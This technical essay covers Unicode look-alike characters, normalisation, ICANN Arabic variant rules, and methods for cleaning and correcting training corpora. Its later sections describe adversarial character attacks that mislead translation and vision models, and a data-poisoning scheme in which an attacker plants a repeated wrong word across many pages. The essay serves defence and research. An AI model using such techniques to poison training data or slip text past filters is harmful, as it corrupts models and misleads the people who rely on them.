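| Skeleton | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above |

The two dots are different Hebrew marks, but they have the same prototype. On a right-to-left line, the strings look different and have different skeletons. The standard test assumes a left-to-right line unless a program specifies otherwise.

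Lelis notes that his confusables library for the programming language Ruby doesn't support this part. The library could therefore miss pairs like the Hebrew one, but the omission doesn't affect comparisons between two words written only in Arabic letters, because the display reverses both in the same way.

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described Trojan Source, an attack on program code in which invisible control characters change the order in which the code appears on screen. A programmer reviewing it may see a harmless comment where the computer runs a command. Boucher and Anderson also gave two functions names that differed only in a look-alike letter. Comparing skeletons can catch the look-alike names, but it doesn't help much with the reordering, because it compares only names and the control characters can sit in comments and quoted text.

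### Normalisation and the long s

NFC and NFKC use equivalences that Unicode defines for particular characters, regardless of how the characters look. NFC applies only canonical equivalence, which connects different encodings of one character, such as the two versions of ä. NFKC also applies compatibility equivalence, which is looser and connects, for example, the single-character lj with the separate letters l and j.

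| Input | NFC | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| lj as one character (U+01C9) | no change | l and j | l and j |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | no change | no change | Latin a |
| Digit 1 (U+0031) | no change | no change | l |
| Long s, ſ (U+017F) | no change | s | f |
| Non-joiner (U+200C) | no change | no change | removed |

Unicode defines no canonical or compatibility equivalence between Cyrillic а and Latin a. Merging such letters could cause errors when text changes case. ICANN's *String Similarity Evaluation Data* (2026) gives the example of Latin capital N and Greek capital Ν, which look identical but have the lowercase forms n and ν. If normalisation merged the capitals, a program that converted a Greek heading to lowercase would put a Latin n in it.

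Canonical equivalence does not always match how a letter looks by itself. In spellings of رئيس ("leader"), NFC replaces dotted Arabic yeh plus a hamza with the standard character ئ, but leaves dotless yeh plus a hamza unchanged. The two sequences can look the same because fonts should remove the dots when a hamza follows, as r12a's *Arabic script homographs* explains.

Normalisation and skeletons can conflict, as they do with the long s. NFKC rewrites the old spelling ſight as "sight" because ſ is a form of s, but the skeleton test matches it with "fight" because a reader might mistake ſ for f. A program that applies NFKC first will therefore miss the resemblance to "fight", and one that calculates the skeleton directly won't match the word with "sight".

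Such conflicts are rare, affecting 31 of the table's roughly 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The long s shouldn't cause trouble in identifiers, because the Unicode Consortium's default profile excludes every character that NFKC would replace.

### Checking scripts and digits

To detect an imitation of "paypal" by its skeleton, a program needs the real name for comparison, but it can check for mixed scripts using the string alone. Unicode records which scripts use each character, and a string's resolved script set contains the scripts that all its characters share. The string is mixed-script if this set is empty and single-script otherwise.

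The digits 0–9 and most punctuation marks count as belonging to every script, so they never make a string mixed. Many other digits have scripts of their own, so a Latin word with a Bengali digit in it is mixed-script. Japanese uses several scripts together, so each of its characters also belongs to a combined Japanese set. The Unicode Consortium works through several versions of "Circle" (the table leaves out a second set that combines Latin with Chinese characters):

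| String | Characters | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | all Latin | Latin | single-script |
| СігсӀе | all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | single-script |
| Сirсlе | Latin i, r and l, the rest Cyrillic | empty | mixed-script |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit 1 | Latin | single-script |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | mathematical letters | all scripts | single-script |
| ねガ | two Japanese scripts | Japanese | single-script |

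Only the third string fails the check. The version with a digit and the one in mathematical letters pass, although both can look like the first.

The resolved script sets also divide confusable strings into classes:

- **Single-script confusables** have the same skeleton and at least one script in common. Examples are "modem" and "modern", or Croatian ljeto ("summer") written with and without the single character lj.
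- **Mixed-script confusables** have the same skeleton but no script in common, like "paypal" and its partly Cyrillic twin.
- **Whole-script confusables** are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script. "Scope" and the Cyrillic ѕсоре are such a pair when both are in small letters.

A check for mixed scripts can't detect the Cyrillic ѕсоре, because all its letters are Cyrillic. The surrounding text may help. The Unicode Consortium points out that the Latin "circle" is normal in circle.com, and its Cyrillic look-alike could be equally normal before .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russia. A browser might reasonably warn users if the two names swapped endings. But many legitimate addresses also combine a name in one script with an ending in another, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that an address is deceptive.

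How much mixing to allow depends on the application. The Unicode Consortium defines six restriction levels, each of which includes everything from the levels before it:

| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | basic Latin letters, digits and symbols | circle |
| Single Script | any one script or writing system | ѕсоре, روبشی |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, Korean, or Chinese characters and Bopomofo | Tシャツ ("T-shirt") |
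| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | a Latin word joined to an Arabic one |
| Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts | pаypаl, Ωmega, Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | also characters outside the chosen profile | a name with rare symbols |

Cyrillic and Greek are exceptions at the fourth level because so many of their letters resemble Latin ones. As the last examples show, a system strict enough to reject the false "paypal" for mixing scripts also rejects the legitimate name Toys-Я-Us.

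Digits need a separate check, because a script check can accept a mixture of number systems. For each digit, a program subtracts the digit's value from its code point, which gives the code point of that number system's zero. The Persian ۲ is U+06F2, so its zero is U+06F0. The Arabic ١ is U+0661, so its zero is U+0660. A string that contains both has two different zeros, so it mixes number systems. The same check catches some uses of the Bengali digit four, ৪, which looks like an 8. A script check accepts "1৪", since the digit 1 is allowed with any script, but the number check finds two zeros. The number check still accepts a number written entirely in Bengali digits, even if a reader mistakes the four for an eight.

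### ICANN's variant sets for Arabic

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots. The last label, such as "com", is the top-level domain, and the root zone is the list of all top-level domains. ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Arabic Script* (2025) determines which labels in Arabic letters can go on that list and which count as versions of each other.

The rules allow 128 code points, all of them letters in active use. They exclude digits, the hyphen and all separate marks, partly because some languages require marks that others treat as optional. They also exclude the zero-width non-joiner, so the Persian for "a letter" can't be spelled normally as a top-level domain.

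Some of the 128 letters belong to one of 16 variant sets. Once someone has registered a label, nobody else can register a label that differs only by replacing letters with others from the same set. ICANN classifies these variants as either "blocked", which nobody can register, or "allocatable", which only the holder of the original label can apply for.

Whether a variant is allocatable or blocked depends on how people write. ICANN makes the Arabic yeh (U+064A) and the Persian yeh (U+06CC) allocatable variants because a user may type either one, depending on the keyboard. The Arabic and Persian forms of kaf are allocatable for a similar reason. A variant can also be allocatable in only one direction. Arabic writers often replace the dotted ending ة with ه, so the holder of a label with ة can apply for the version with ه, but the reverse is blocked.

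The number of variants grows quickly, as Milo showed with "Meccan". Sixteen further rules limit it by forbidding certain pairs of characters within one label. For example, a label can't contain both forms of kaf, or both the Persian yeh and the dotless ى, but it can contain both the Persian and Arabic yeh.

As in the skeleton test, a program can pick one letter to represent each set and compare the resulting strings. The main difference is that experts on Arabic script chose these sets based on spelling habits as well as appearance, and included some letters that most readers can tell apart. For example, ف (f) and ق (q) are blocked variants, although their forms in the middle of a word differ by one dot. This is probably because West African spelling uses ڢ for f and ڧ for q. That q looks like the ordinary ف, so all four letters ended up in one set.

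ICANN's rules would treat the Urdu words فلم ("film") and قلم ("pen") as versions of one label. Whoever registered one would prevent everyone else from registering the other. This is a small loss for top-level domains, but it shows that even variant sets can group words with different meanings.

### "Scanning" and "vegetative" in both systems

The Persian words روبشی ("scanning") and رویشی ("vegetative") pass all the script and digit checks because each uses common letters from a single script and contains no numbers. NFC and NFKC leave both words unchanged because Unicode encodes their dotted letters as indivisible characters.

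In the skeleton test, decomposition and the removal of invisible characters have no effect, and the display order reverses both words. The words then differ only in their third letter, so their skeletons can match only if confusables.txt gives ب (U+0628) and ی (U+06CC) the same prototype. That would be surprising, because the Unicode Consortium removed pairs that are always visually distinct at common sizes. These letters have different numbers of dots inside a word and different shapes at the end of one. The words should therefore count as distinct, and the two letters' entries in any given version of the file show whether they do.

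The result for the harmless variant روبشي, which ends in an Arabic yeh, also depends on the table, but on a different pair of entries. If they give the two forms of yeh different prototypes, the skeleton test will fail to match two spellings of one word.

ICANN's rules give a definite result for all three spellings:

| Spelling | Meaning | Second letter | Third letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
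| روبشی | scanning | set 2 | no set | set 3 |
| روبشي | scanning | set 2 | no set | set 3 |
| رویشی | vegetative | set 2 | set 3 | set 3 |

In all of the spellings, the first and fourth letters are outside any set. The two spellings of "scanning" are variants of each other because their last letters are in the same set. "Vegetative" is a separate label because the rules define no variants for ب.

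Set 2 has two letters and set 3 has eight, so "scanning" has 2 × 8 = 16 possible strings, including the original. Only one of the other 15, the version with the Arabic yeh, is available to the label's holder. "Vegetative" has two letters from set 3, so it has 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 possible strings. Its holder could apply for three others, with an Arabic yeh in the third position, the last position or both. No string is on both lists, because only one list has strings with ب as the third letter, and all of its strings do.

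ICANN's rules handle this example well because they merge the encoding variant and keep the real-word error separate. But someone could still register "vegetative" as a top-level domain alongside "scanning" and confuse readers.

ICANN has a separate review for that risk. For its 2026 application round, it had experts grade the similarity of characters from 1 (identical or nearly so) to 5 (distinct). According to ICANN's *String Similarity Data for top-level domains, available for Public Comment* (2025), grades 1 to 3 indicate probable similarity. A program uses the grades to group labels that might be too similar, and a human panel makes the final decision and can overrule the program.

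The experts also considered how underlining a link in a browser can hide marks below letters. Inside a word, ب and ی differ only in the dots below them. Unlike a fixed variant set, a panel can take such conditions into account for a particular pair of labels.

### False alarms and missing pairs

Whether two characters look alike depends on the font, but confusables.txt lists only one mapping for each character. The Unicode Consortium based the table mainly on fonts that the major operating systems use in menus and address bars, so some of its pairs look different in other fonts.

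*Whisper visual-confusables* (2026), a dataset from the security company Whisper Security, compares 2,402 pairs of characters pixel by pixel in the three sets of fonts that browsers use in the address bar. An attacker imitating a domain can choose the letters that match best in a victim's browser, so it helps defenders to know which letters those are. The results apply only to those fonts, and the same address may look different in an email.

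The table also causes false alarms because it treats similarity as transitive. If A looks like B and B looks like C, then A and C count as alike even when they look different. The Unicode Consortium treats the Turkish dotless ı as confusable with i because the two look the same under an accent, even though they are easy to tell apart without one. It considered measuring how similar each pair is, but decided that this would take too much computing and more detailed data.

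In ICANN's similarity data, chains of resemblance can link strings that hardly anyone would confuse. The Latin n resembles the Greek ν when both are capitalized, and the small ν resembles the Latin v, so ICANN's program puts "ana" and "ava" in the same group. The experts' grades reduce this problem, because n and v themselves have no grade indicating similarity. Skeletons have no grades, so comparing them shows only whether two strings match.

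Even an accurate table of confusable characters produces many false alarms. The Unicode Consortium warns that checking whether a string has any look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. For example, the Russian word оса ("wasp") is confusable with "oca", the name of an Andean vegetable, because all three of its letters have Latin look-alikes. Comparing new names with a list of existing ones produces fewer false alarms but protects only the names on the list.

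paultendo, in *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, raises the opposite objection, that the data miss too much outside the Latin alphabet. He had a program draw characters from 12 scripts and compare the images, with a score of 1 for identical ones. In 563 pairs of characters from different scripts, the average score was above 0.7. Of these, 315 involved only Latin, Cyrillic and Greek, which he agrees that the Unicode table covers. He writes that no existing standard covers the other 248.

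That claim overstates how one-sided the table is, because the table doesn't need an entry for every pair. The Coptic letter ⲥ and the Cyrillic с both have the Latin c as their prototype, so the skeleton test matches them with each other even though neither is Latin. The Thai zero ๐ and the Devanagari zero ०, one of paultendo's own examples, also share a Latin prototype.

Script checks can also catch pairs that the table leaves out. In paultendo's *248 cross-script confusable pairs that no standard covers*, the Arabic alef ا has a similarity score of 0.887 with a Korean vertical stroke. Putting that stroke into an Arabic word would mix Arabic with Korean, which every level up to Moderately Restrictive forbids. paultendo compared the letters in isolation and notes that many forms of alef would be less confusing in connected text.

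Other gaps are real, such as the Georgian letter ი (U+10D8), which paultendo found was missing from version 17.0.0 of the table. He also found that ICANN's Georgian rules define no variants. A character without an entry is its own prototype, so the skeleton test can't match it with anything unless another character maps to it. The practical risk from this letter seems limited because he measured only a moderate resemblance and found it in just four fonts. He has proposed a pair containing this letter, along with several other pairs, to the Unicode Consortium.

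The table isn't complete for Latin either. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo found the missing lookalikes in 96 scripts. Nearly half were simple vertical strokes from obscure scripts. Many systems would reject such characters anyway, because the Unicode Consortium's default profile excludes historic scripts and those in limited use. The Consortium also gives limited-use scripts lower priority when it looks for confusable characters, so the table offers less protection to a system that allows those scripts for its users.

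The table omits some confusable strings because it maps single characters and can't describe two different sequences that look the same. For example, the Tamil word "shri" can begin with either of two letters that are normally easy to tell apart, but on some very common systems both spellings look identical once the letters combine. Neither letter should be the other's prototype, because the mapping would also apply in words where the two look different. The Unicode Consortium lists support for such sequences as a possible improvement and says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

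## Which of these defences work on training text

The Unicode and ICANN rules protect short names, which a registry can refuse. A training corpus is running text in many languages, and its developers want to keep most of it. It is normal for a Persian article to give an instrument's name in Latin letters, and for a physics paper to use many Greek symbols. The Unicode Consortium notes that excluding a character from identifiers doesn't affect its use in documents.

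Some of the checks are still useful for a corpus if developers use them to compare or flag text, not to reject or rewrite it.

### Skeletons as hidden keys

The Unicode Consortium warns against replacing even names with their skeletons, a method a developer might try on every text to remove all look-alikes at once. It writes that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", because the result is a jumble of scripts.

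The damage would be even worse in running text. The Russian word сад ("garden") would become Latin c and a followed by Cyrillic д, which has no Latin lookalike. In English, the year 2010 would become "2OlO". Persian words would come out backwards, in display order, so a program that saved the result as text would turn درس ("lesson") into سرد ("cold").

A program can avoid this damage by using skeletons only as temporary keys for comparison and leaving the text unchanged. This works well for removing duplicates. In the earlier example of a 1,000-character text, 20 scattered look-alikes reduced the similarity between two copies to 69%, but their skeletons are identical if the table covers all the replaced letters. False matches do little harm, because two long documents will hardly ever have the same skeleton unless one is a copy of the other.

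Calculating the keys takes a modest amount of computing. Most of it goes to arranging right-to-left text in display order, a step that a program can skip for text without right-to-left characters. But a developer who compares a new crawl with an old one has to calculate both sets of keys with the same version of the table.

Skeletons are riskier for word lists because single words are short and false matches are common. A filter for "modem" would also match "modern". According to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the developers of Ergo, a chat server, dealt with this by dropping the rule that turns m into rn.

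A correctly transcribed "ſuck" from an old book would match an obscenity unless the program applied NFKC before calculating the skeleton. paultendo surveyed a dozen systems that check for confusable names and found none that uses this order. That makes sense for names, where the check is for what a reader might mistake the string for, but a filter for old books has to identify the word the printer meant.

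### Mixed scripts within a word

Checking each word for mixed scripts is more useful than checking a whole document, because a whole-document check would flag every Persian article that contains the abbreviation "SEM". The word-level check catches "pаypаl" with Cyrillic letters, and it takes little computation because the program only has to look up the script of each character.

The check misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic ѕсоре. In an English paragraph, a program can instead flag any Cyrillic word whose skeleton is a common English word.

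The mixed-script check also misses substitutions within one script, such as the Uyghur letter U+06D0 in an Arabic word. The Unicode Consortium also suggests checking whether all the characters of a string belong to the normal alphabet of some language, and a developer can adapt that check for these cases. If the corpus is already sorted by language, the program only needs to compare each text with one alphabet. But foreign names and quotations will cause false alarms, and an error in the sorting will make a whole document look suspicious.

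Science writing has many legitimate mixtures of scripts. The abbreviation µm, for "micrometre", can start with either the micro sign (U+00B5), which Unicode counts as common to all scripts, or the Greek letter mu (U+03BC). Only the spelling with the Greek letter counts as mixed-script. NFKC replaces the micro sign with the Greek letter, so a developer who normalises the text before checking it will get a false alarm for nearly every µm in a microscopy paper.

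A mixed-script word deserves a closer look, but a program should replace the odd letter only if the rest of the word is in the script of the surrounding text and the repaired spelling is a common word. Even then, some repairs will be wrong. For example, an article about phishing may print the false "pаypаl" next to the real one, and "correcting" it would erase the difference the article is trying to show.

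### Normal forms

NFC is the safest of these steps because it doesn't change how the text should look, and it takes little compute. But it leaves look-alikes from other scripts and the regional forms of yeh and kaf unchanged.

NFKC does more, for better and worse:

| Original text | After NFKC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ﬁeld, with f and i as one character | field | removes a relic of typesetting |
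| ﺏ, a code point for one form of beh | ب | restores the ordinary Arabic letter |
| ſight | sight | modernises the spelling |
| 10⁵ | 105 | changes the number |
| m² | m2 | loses the superscript |

The first two rows are especially useful for text from PDF files, which often contain such characters. The last two are a good reason to avoid NFKC for mathematics and science, or at least to protect superscripts before applying it. A developer who needs NFKC only to find duplicates can apply it to a temporary copy, as Lowry-Duda and colleagues did with library books.

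### Invisible characters and regional letters

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues suggest removing a standard set of invisible characters, because these generally don't affect a text's meaning. That works for English but not for Persian, which needs the zero width non-joiner. According to the Unicode Consortium, the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is also wrong without a non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs a zero width joiner to look right.

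A better rule keeps invisible characters only where they have a visible effect. The Unicode Consortium's rule for Persian names, which allows a non-joiner only between letters that would otherwise connect, also works on running text. It would delete a non-joiner from the middle of "paypal", because Latin letters don't connect, and one after the Persian ر, which doesn't connect to the next letter. It would keep the one in نامه‌ای ("a letter").

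*L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) reports a similar approach for a collection of Marathi sentences labelled with parts of speech. The collection's developers kept joiners and non-joiners that changed a word's appearance and removed the redundant ones. They also merged letters and signs that look identical but have different code points.

Control characters that reorder or delete text need separate treatment. Boucher and colleagues recommend rearranging the stored letters into the order a reader would see. Removing only the controls would leave the letters out of order. Characters that delete text have few legitimate uses, so a program can carry out the deletion or flag the document.

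A program needs to know what language a text is in before it can merge the regional forms of yeh and kaf. With the right rules, merging removes many encoding variants with little computation, and in Doctor and colleagues' tests it slightly improved most of the language models. The main risk is text in several languages. A Persian article may quote an Arabic poem or the Qur'an, and a program that applied the Persian rules to the whole page would change the spelling of the quotation. Identifying the language of each paragraph separately would help, but language identification is less reliable on short texts.

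### What corpus developers do

Published descriptions of recent corpora mention normalisation much more often than checks for confusable letters. *EstLLM* (2026), which presents an Estonian language model, describes applying NFKC to a national corpus, cleaning it, filtering it for quality and language, and then removing near-duplicates. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports sorting documents by language, using the program ftfy to repair garbled characters such as "Ã©" in place of é, and removing exact and near duplicates. *DeepRAG* (2025) describes a Hindi corpus of about 2.7 million samples, processed with NFC and a normaliser made for Indian languages.

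None of these three lists of cleaning steps includes comparing skeletons or flagging mixed-script words. Other filters might remove some altered text by chance. *EstLLM*'s developers discarded web pages if more than 70% of the tokens were non-alphabetic or the average word was shorter than 3 or longer than 12 characters. But a page with a few Cyrillic letters in its English words would pass both tests, because a Cyrillic а is also a letter and swapping it for a Latin a doesn't change the word's length.

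Some developers remove all foreign characters. *ULTRA* (2026), which presents a system that recommends Urdu news, deleted all Latin letters and the digits 0–9 from its text. This removes Latin look-alikes, but also names, dates and abbreviations written in those characters. Cleaning a Persian corpus this way would remove "SEM", the best clue to the right word, from the sentences about "vegetative" microscopes.

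*CorIL* (2025), a collection of translations between Indian languages, excludes sentences with characters outside a language's normal Unicode range and, to tidy up encodings, replaces accented letters with plain ones. In a European language, removing accents can create new ambiguities by merging different words, such as the French pêche ("peach" or "fishing") and péché ("sin").

The order of the steps also matters. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a text recognition model trained on transcriptions from several sources. These contained stray formatting marks and watermark text that hardly bothered readers but interfered with removing duplicates, so the developers normalised the transcriptions before comparing them. Look-alike letters should likewise be normalised before duplicates are removed.

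Text extracted from PDFs may need repair before any of these defences are applied. *Sunflower* (2025), a paper on a model for Ugandan languages, reports that PDFs from diverse sources tended to produce wrong Unicode characters. These errors come from the file or the extraction program, so they can affect every page of a document in the same way.

### Restoring disguised words

Fixed tables cover only known look-alikes, so Cooper and colleagues tested whether language models could restore the original words without a table. They replaced words in ordinary tweets with altered spellings they had found in real offensive tweets, so that they could compare each result with the exact original.

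They tried two methods. In the indirect one, a program replaces every non-Latin character with a blank, so "аpрle" with Cyrillic а and р becomes "_p_le", and the model fills in the gaps. In the direct one, the model receives the altered text and identifies which characters to replace. Both prompts included a few worked examples.

The table shows the average cosine similarity between the restored and the correct text, where 1 means a perfect match. The first column covers 28,746 tweets that the researchers altered. The second covers 700 real tweets with look-alikes, which people restored by hand for comparison.

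| Method | Altered tweets | Real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| cyrtranslit | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| No treatment | 0.64 | 0.53 |

NFC and NFKD, which separates characters where NFKC combines them, were no better than doing nothing. Unidecode and cyrtranslit helped somewhat, but they transliterate, choosing Latin letters by sound. They turn the Cyrillic р, which looks like a Latin p, into r, so "аpрle" becomes "aprle".

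The direct method was better because it keeps the shape of the missing letter as a clue. The indirect method has no letters to work from when a word consists entirely of look-alikes, because each one becomes a blank.

The restored text was also good enough for filtering. When GPT-4o-mini restored the tweets using the direct method, all four hate speech detectors had F1 scores within 0.02 of their scores on tweets restored by people. Both language models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

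On the real tweets, the best method still left an average of 3.44 character differences from the human version, though some of these may be harmless. The prompts also included an instruction to replace all non-Latin characters, which would ruin a Russian quotation. The altered spellings were mostly Cyrillic look-alikes in Latin text, so the results don't show how well the method works for Arabic or Persian.

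Running a language model over billions of pages is expensive, so a developer would first need a cheap check, such as the one for mixed scripts, to select the suspicious words. The model could then generate a replacement for each one, and the program could reject any output that changed the rest of the sentence.

### Reading the text as an image

Boucher and colleagues proposed a more general defence in *Bad Characters*. A program draws the text as an image, reads it back with OCR and passes the result to the model. Strings that look the same then usually produce the same code points, and the model doesn't need retraining.

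The test of OCR used an English-to-French translation model and 500 altered sentences for each kind of attack. The OCR program, Tesseract, had been adapted to the font used for the images. It stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deleting characters, and most of those that used look-alikes. But it also made mistakes in ordinary sentences, which lowered their translation scores by 6.2%.

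OCR errors matter more for a corpus than for a single translation, because most documents have no disguised words and reading them all back with OCR would add errors to clean text. In Arabic and Persian, some of these errors would be wrong dots that produce another valid word. The defence therefore makes more sense as a second check on text that another method has already flagged.

OCR can't settle every case either. If a font draws two letters identically, the image doesn't show which one the writer used, so the program has to choose the more likely one. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) found in *When Vision Fails* that attackers can also design readable text that misleads models that work from images.

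### Correcting real-word errors

If a Persian text has رویشی ("vegetative") where the writer meant روبشی ("scanning"), all the checks described so far will accept it, and reading it back from an image will at best reproduce the same wrong word. A program can find the error only by assessing which word fits the context and how easily one turns into the other.

Noisy-channel correction combines these two kinds of evidence. It treats typing or text recognition as a channel that usually passes on the right word but sometimes changes it. If s is the word in the text and w is a word the writer may have meant, Bayes' rule gives the probability of w:

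P(w | s) = P(s | w) × P(w) / P(s)

A language model can estimate P(w), the probability of w in this context. A confusion matrix helps to estimate P(s | w), the probability that the channel turns w into s. P(s) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the w with the largest P(s | w) × P(w).

Suppose OCR software misreads "scanning" as "vegetative" 1% of the time and almost always reads "vegetative" correctly. The text has "vegetative", but the context favours "scanning" by 999 to 1. The two candidates then have these weights:

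- "Scanning", misread: 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999
- "Vegetative", read correctly: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The probability of "scanning" is 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.001), or about 91%. If the context favours neither word, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability of "scanning" is about 1%.

Even in the first case, about one correction in eleven would be wrong. For the program to be right 99% of the time, the context would have to favour "scanning" by about 10,000 to 1. The evidence may be that strong in the name of an electron microscope, but it often won't be in a botany paper that mentions both vegetative tissue and microscopes.

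Magdy and Darwish (2006), in *Arabic OCR Error Correction Using Character Segment Correction*, applied this method to a modern printing of a medieval religious book. They treated every word as possibly wrong because a dictionary check is especially weak in Arabic, where a large share of three-letter sequences are real words.

The correction method learned from 4,000 corrected words how the OCR software confused letters and groups of letters, such as rn and m. It was then tested on another 2,000 words from the same book, 39% of which the software had got wrong. Using only the letter confusions and the frequency of each word, the method reduced the word error rate to 21.8%. Adding a language model that used neighbouring words, and a small allowance for confusions absent from the 4,000 words, reduced it to 11.7%.

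The conditions were favourable because the language model was trained on 16 million words by the main teacher of the book's author. A developer with a mixed web corpus rarely has such closely related text. The researchers also merged the forms of alef and yeh before scoring, and they didn't report real-word errors separately.

### When correction does more harm than good

Kissos (2016), in *Improving Image Documents Retrievability through Image and OCR-Text Correction*, corrected the text of scanned articles from the Arabic newspaper Al-Hayat. His program generates possible corrections from a confusion matrix and ranks them by factors such as word frequency and the neighbouring words. He added a final step that compares the best candidate with the original word and decides which to keep.

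The program rejected 94% of the wrong words, but also 2% of the correct ones. Kissos considers the second figure critical, because most words in OCR text are correct. How much harm it does depends on how many errors there were to begin with:

| Wrong words per million | Wrong words rejected | Correct words rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 94,000 | 18,000 |
| 20,000 | 18,800 | 19,600 |
| 1,000 | 940 | 19,980 |

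The program is very useful on a bad scan, where one word in ten is wrong. In text where one word in a thousand is wrong, it would damage about 21 correct words for every wrong one it caught. The ratio of damaged words to corrected ones would be even worse, because the program often catches a wrong word without finding the right one. The correct word was among the candidates for only 60% of the errors, and it ranked first in only 64% of those cases. A developer would therefore have to set a much stricter threshold for clean text.

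Improving the images helped more than correcting the text. Kissos tried several ways of enlarging each scan and separating ink from paper, and a program selected the version that gave the most plausible text. This reduced the word error rate from 16.5% to 10.4%, and text correction lowered it to 7.3%. He explains that a better image adds information, whereas a corrector has to work with the OCR software's output.

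Newer language models can correct whole passages, but they may also add or drop words. *Evaluating Transformers for OCR Post-Correction in Early Modern Dutch Theatre* (2025) compares five generative models with four sequence-to-sequence models, which are built to turn one text into another. The sequence-to-sequence models generally corrected more errors and had less trouble with added or missing text. The test used old Dutch plays, so it is only weak evidence about Persian science papers or the newest models.

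Automatic correction is most likely to damage rare words, because a language model gives them a low probability even when they are spelled correctly. Names, dialect words and technical terms can all look like mistakes.

A safer approach is to have people check a ranked list of possible errors. For Persian, a program could find all pairs of real words that differ by one dot and calculate the odds of an error each time one of them occurs. Reviewers would start with the most suspicious cases and stop when most of the flagged words turned out to be correct. Al-azzawi and colleagues' CER-HV method ranks lines of handwriting in a similar way.

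When a reviewer can't decide, the developer can leave out the sentence or keep it unchanged. Kissos's program adds a third option for search engines by storing the likely corrections alongside the original word, so a search for "scanning" can find the page even though its text is unchanged.

### Source records and planted errors

Noisy-channel correction assumes that errors occur by accident, at roughly the rates in the confusion matrix. An attacker can repeat the same wrong word in any number of documents. In the earlier example of a rare term with 100 correct documents and 250 planted ones, a language model trained on all 350 may assign the wrong word 2.5 times the probability of the correct one in that context. With a 1% misreading rate, the corrector would then calculate only a 0.4% chance that each planted error is a mistake, and would leave it unchanged.

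One remedy is to estimate the odds from text the attacker couldn't have changed, such as older books or a corpus collected before the suspicious pages appeared. This wouldn't help with a term newer than the trusted text.

Comparing a text with its source gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which word is more common. If a page image clearly shows روبشی and the corpus has رویشی, the error came from the transcription. A second OCR program can make the first comparison, and a person can then check the disagreements. According to Heakl and colleagues, vision-language models outperformed older Arabic OCR programs by an average of 60% in character error rate. But they tend to replace unclear words with plausible ones, so agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than agreement between two different kinds of program.

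For these comparisons, developers have to record where each text came from and what they did to it. The data preparation program in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a speech recognition paper, keeps the source and filename of each recording, counts how many transcripts normalisation changed, and records why it skipped others. The paper recommends that a public release include tests with strings before and after normalisation, because visually similar letters are easy to describe wrongly in words.

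For a text corpus, the equivalent record would include the web address, the crawl date, the OCR program and its version, and the original text. If a rule later turned out to damage Persian, the developer could undo its changes. If someone discovered a planted page, the record would also help them find others from the same website or crawled in the same few days.

Records can't show that the source is honest. If an attacker typed رویشی on his own web page, the copy in the corpus will match the source. Scans aren't always reliable either, since *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) reports that small changes to a page image can make OCR software output words with the opposite meaning. A person can catch this attack by looking at the image, but to catch a false statement on a web page, the developer needs an independent source on the same subject.
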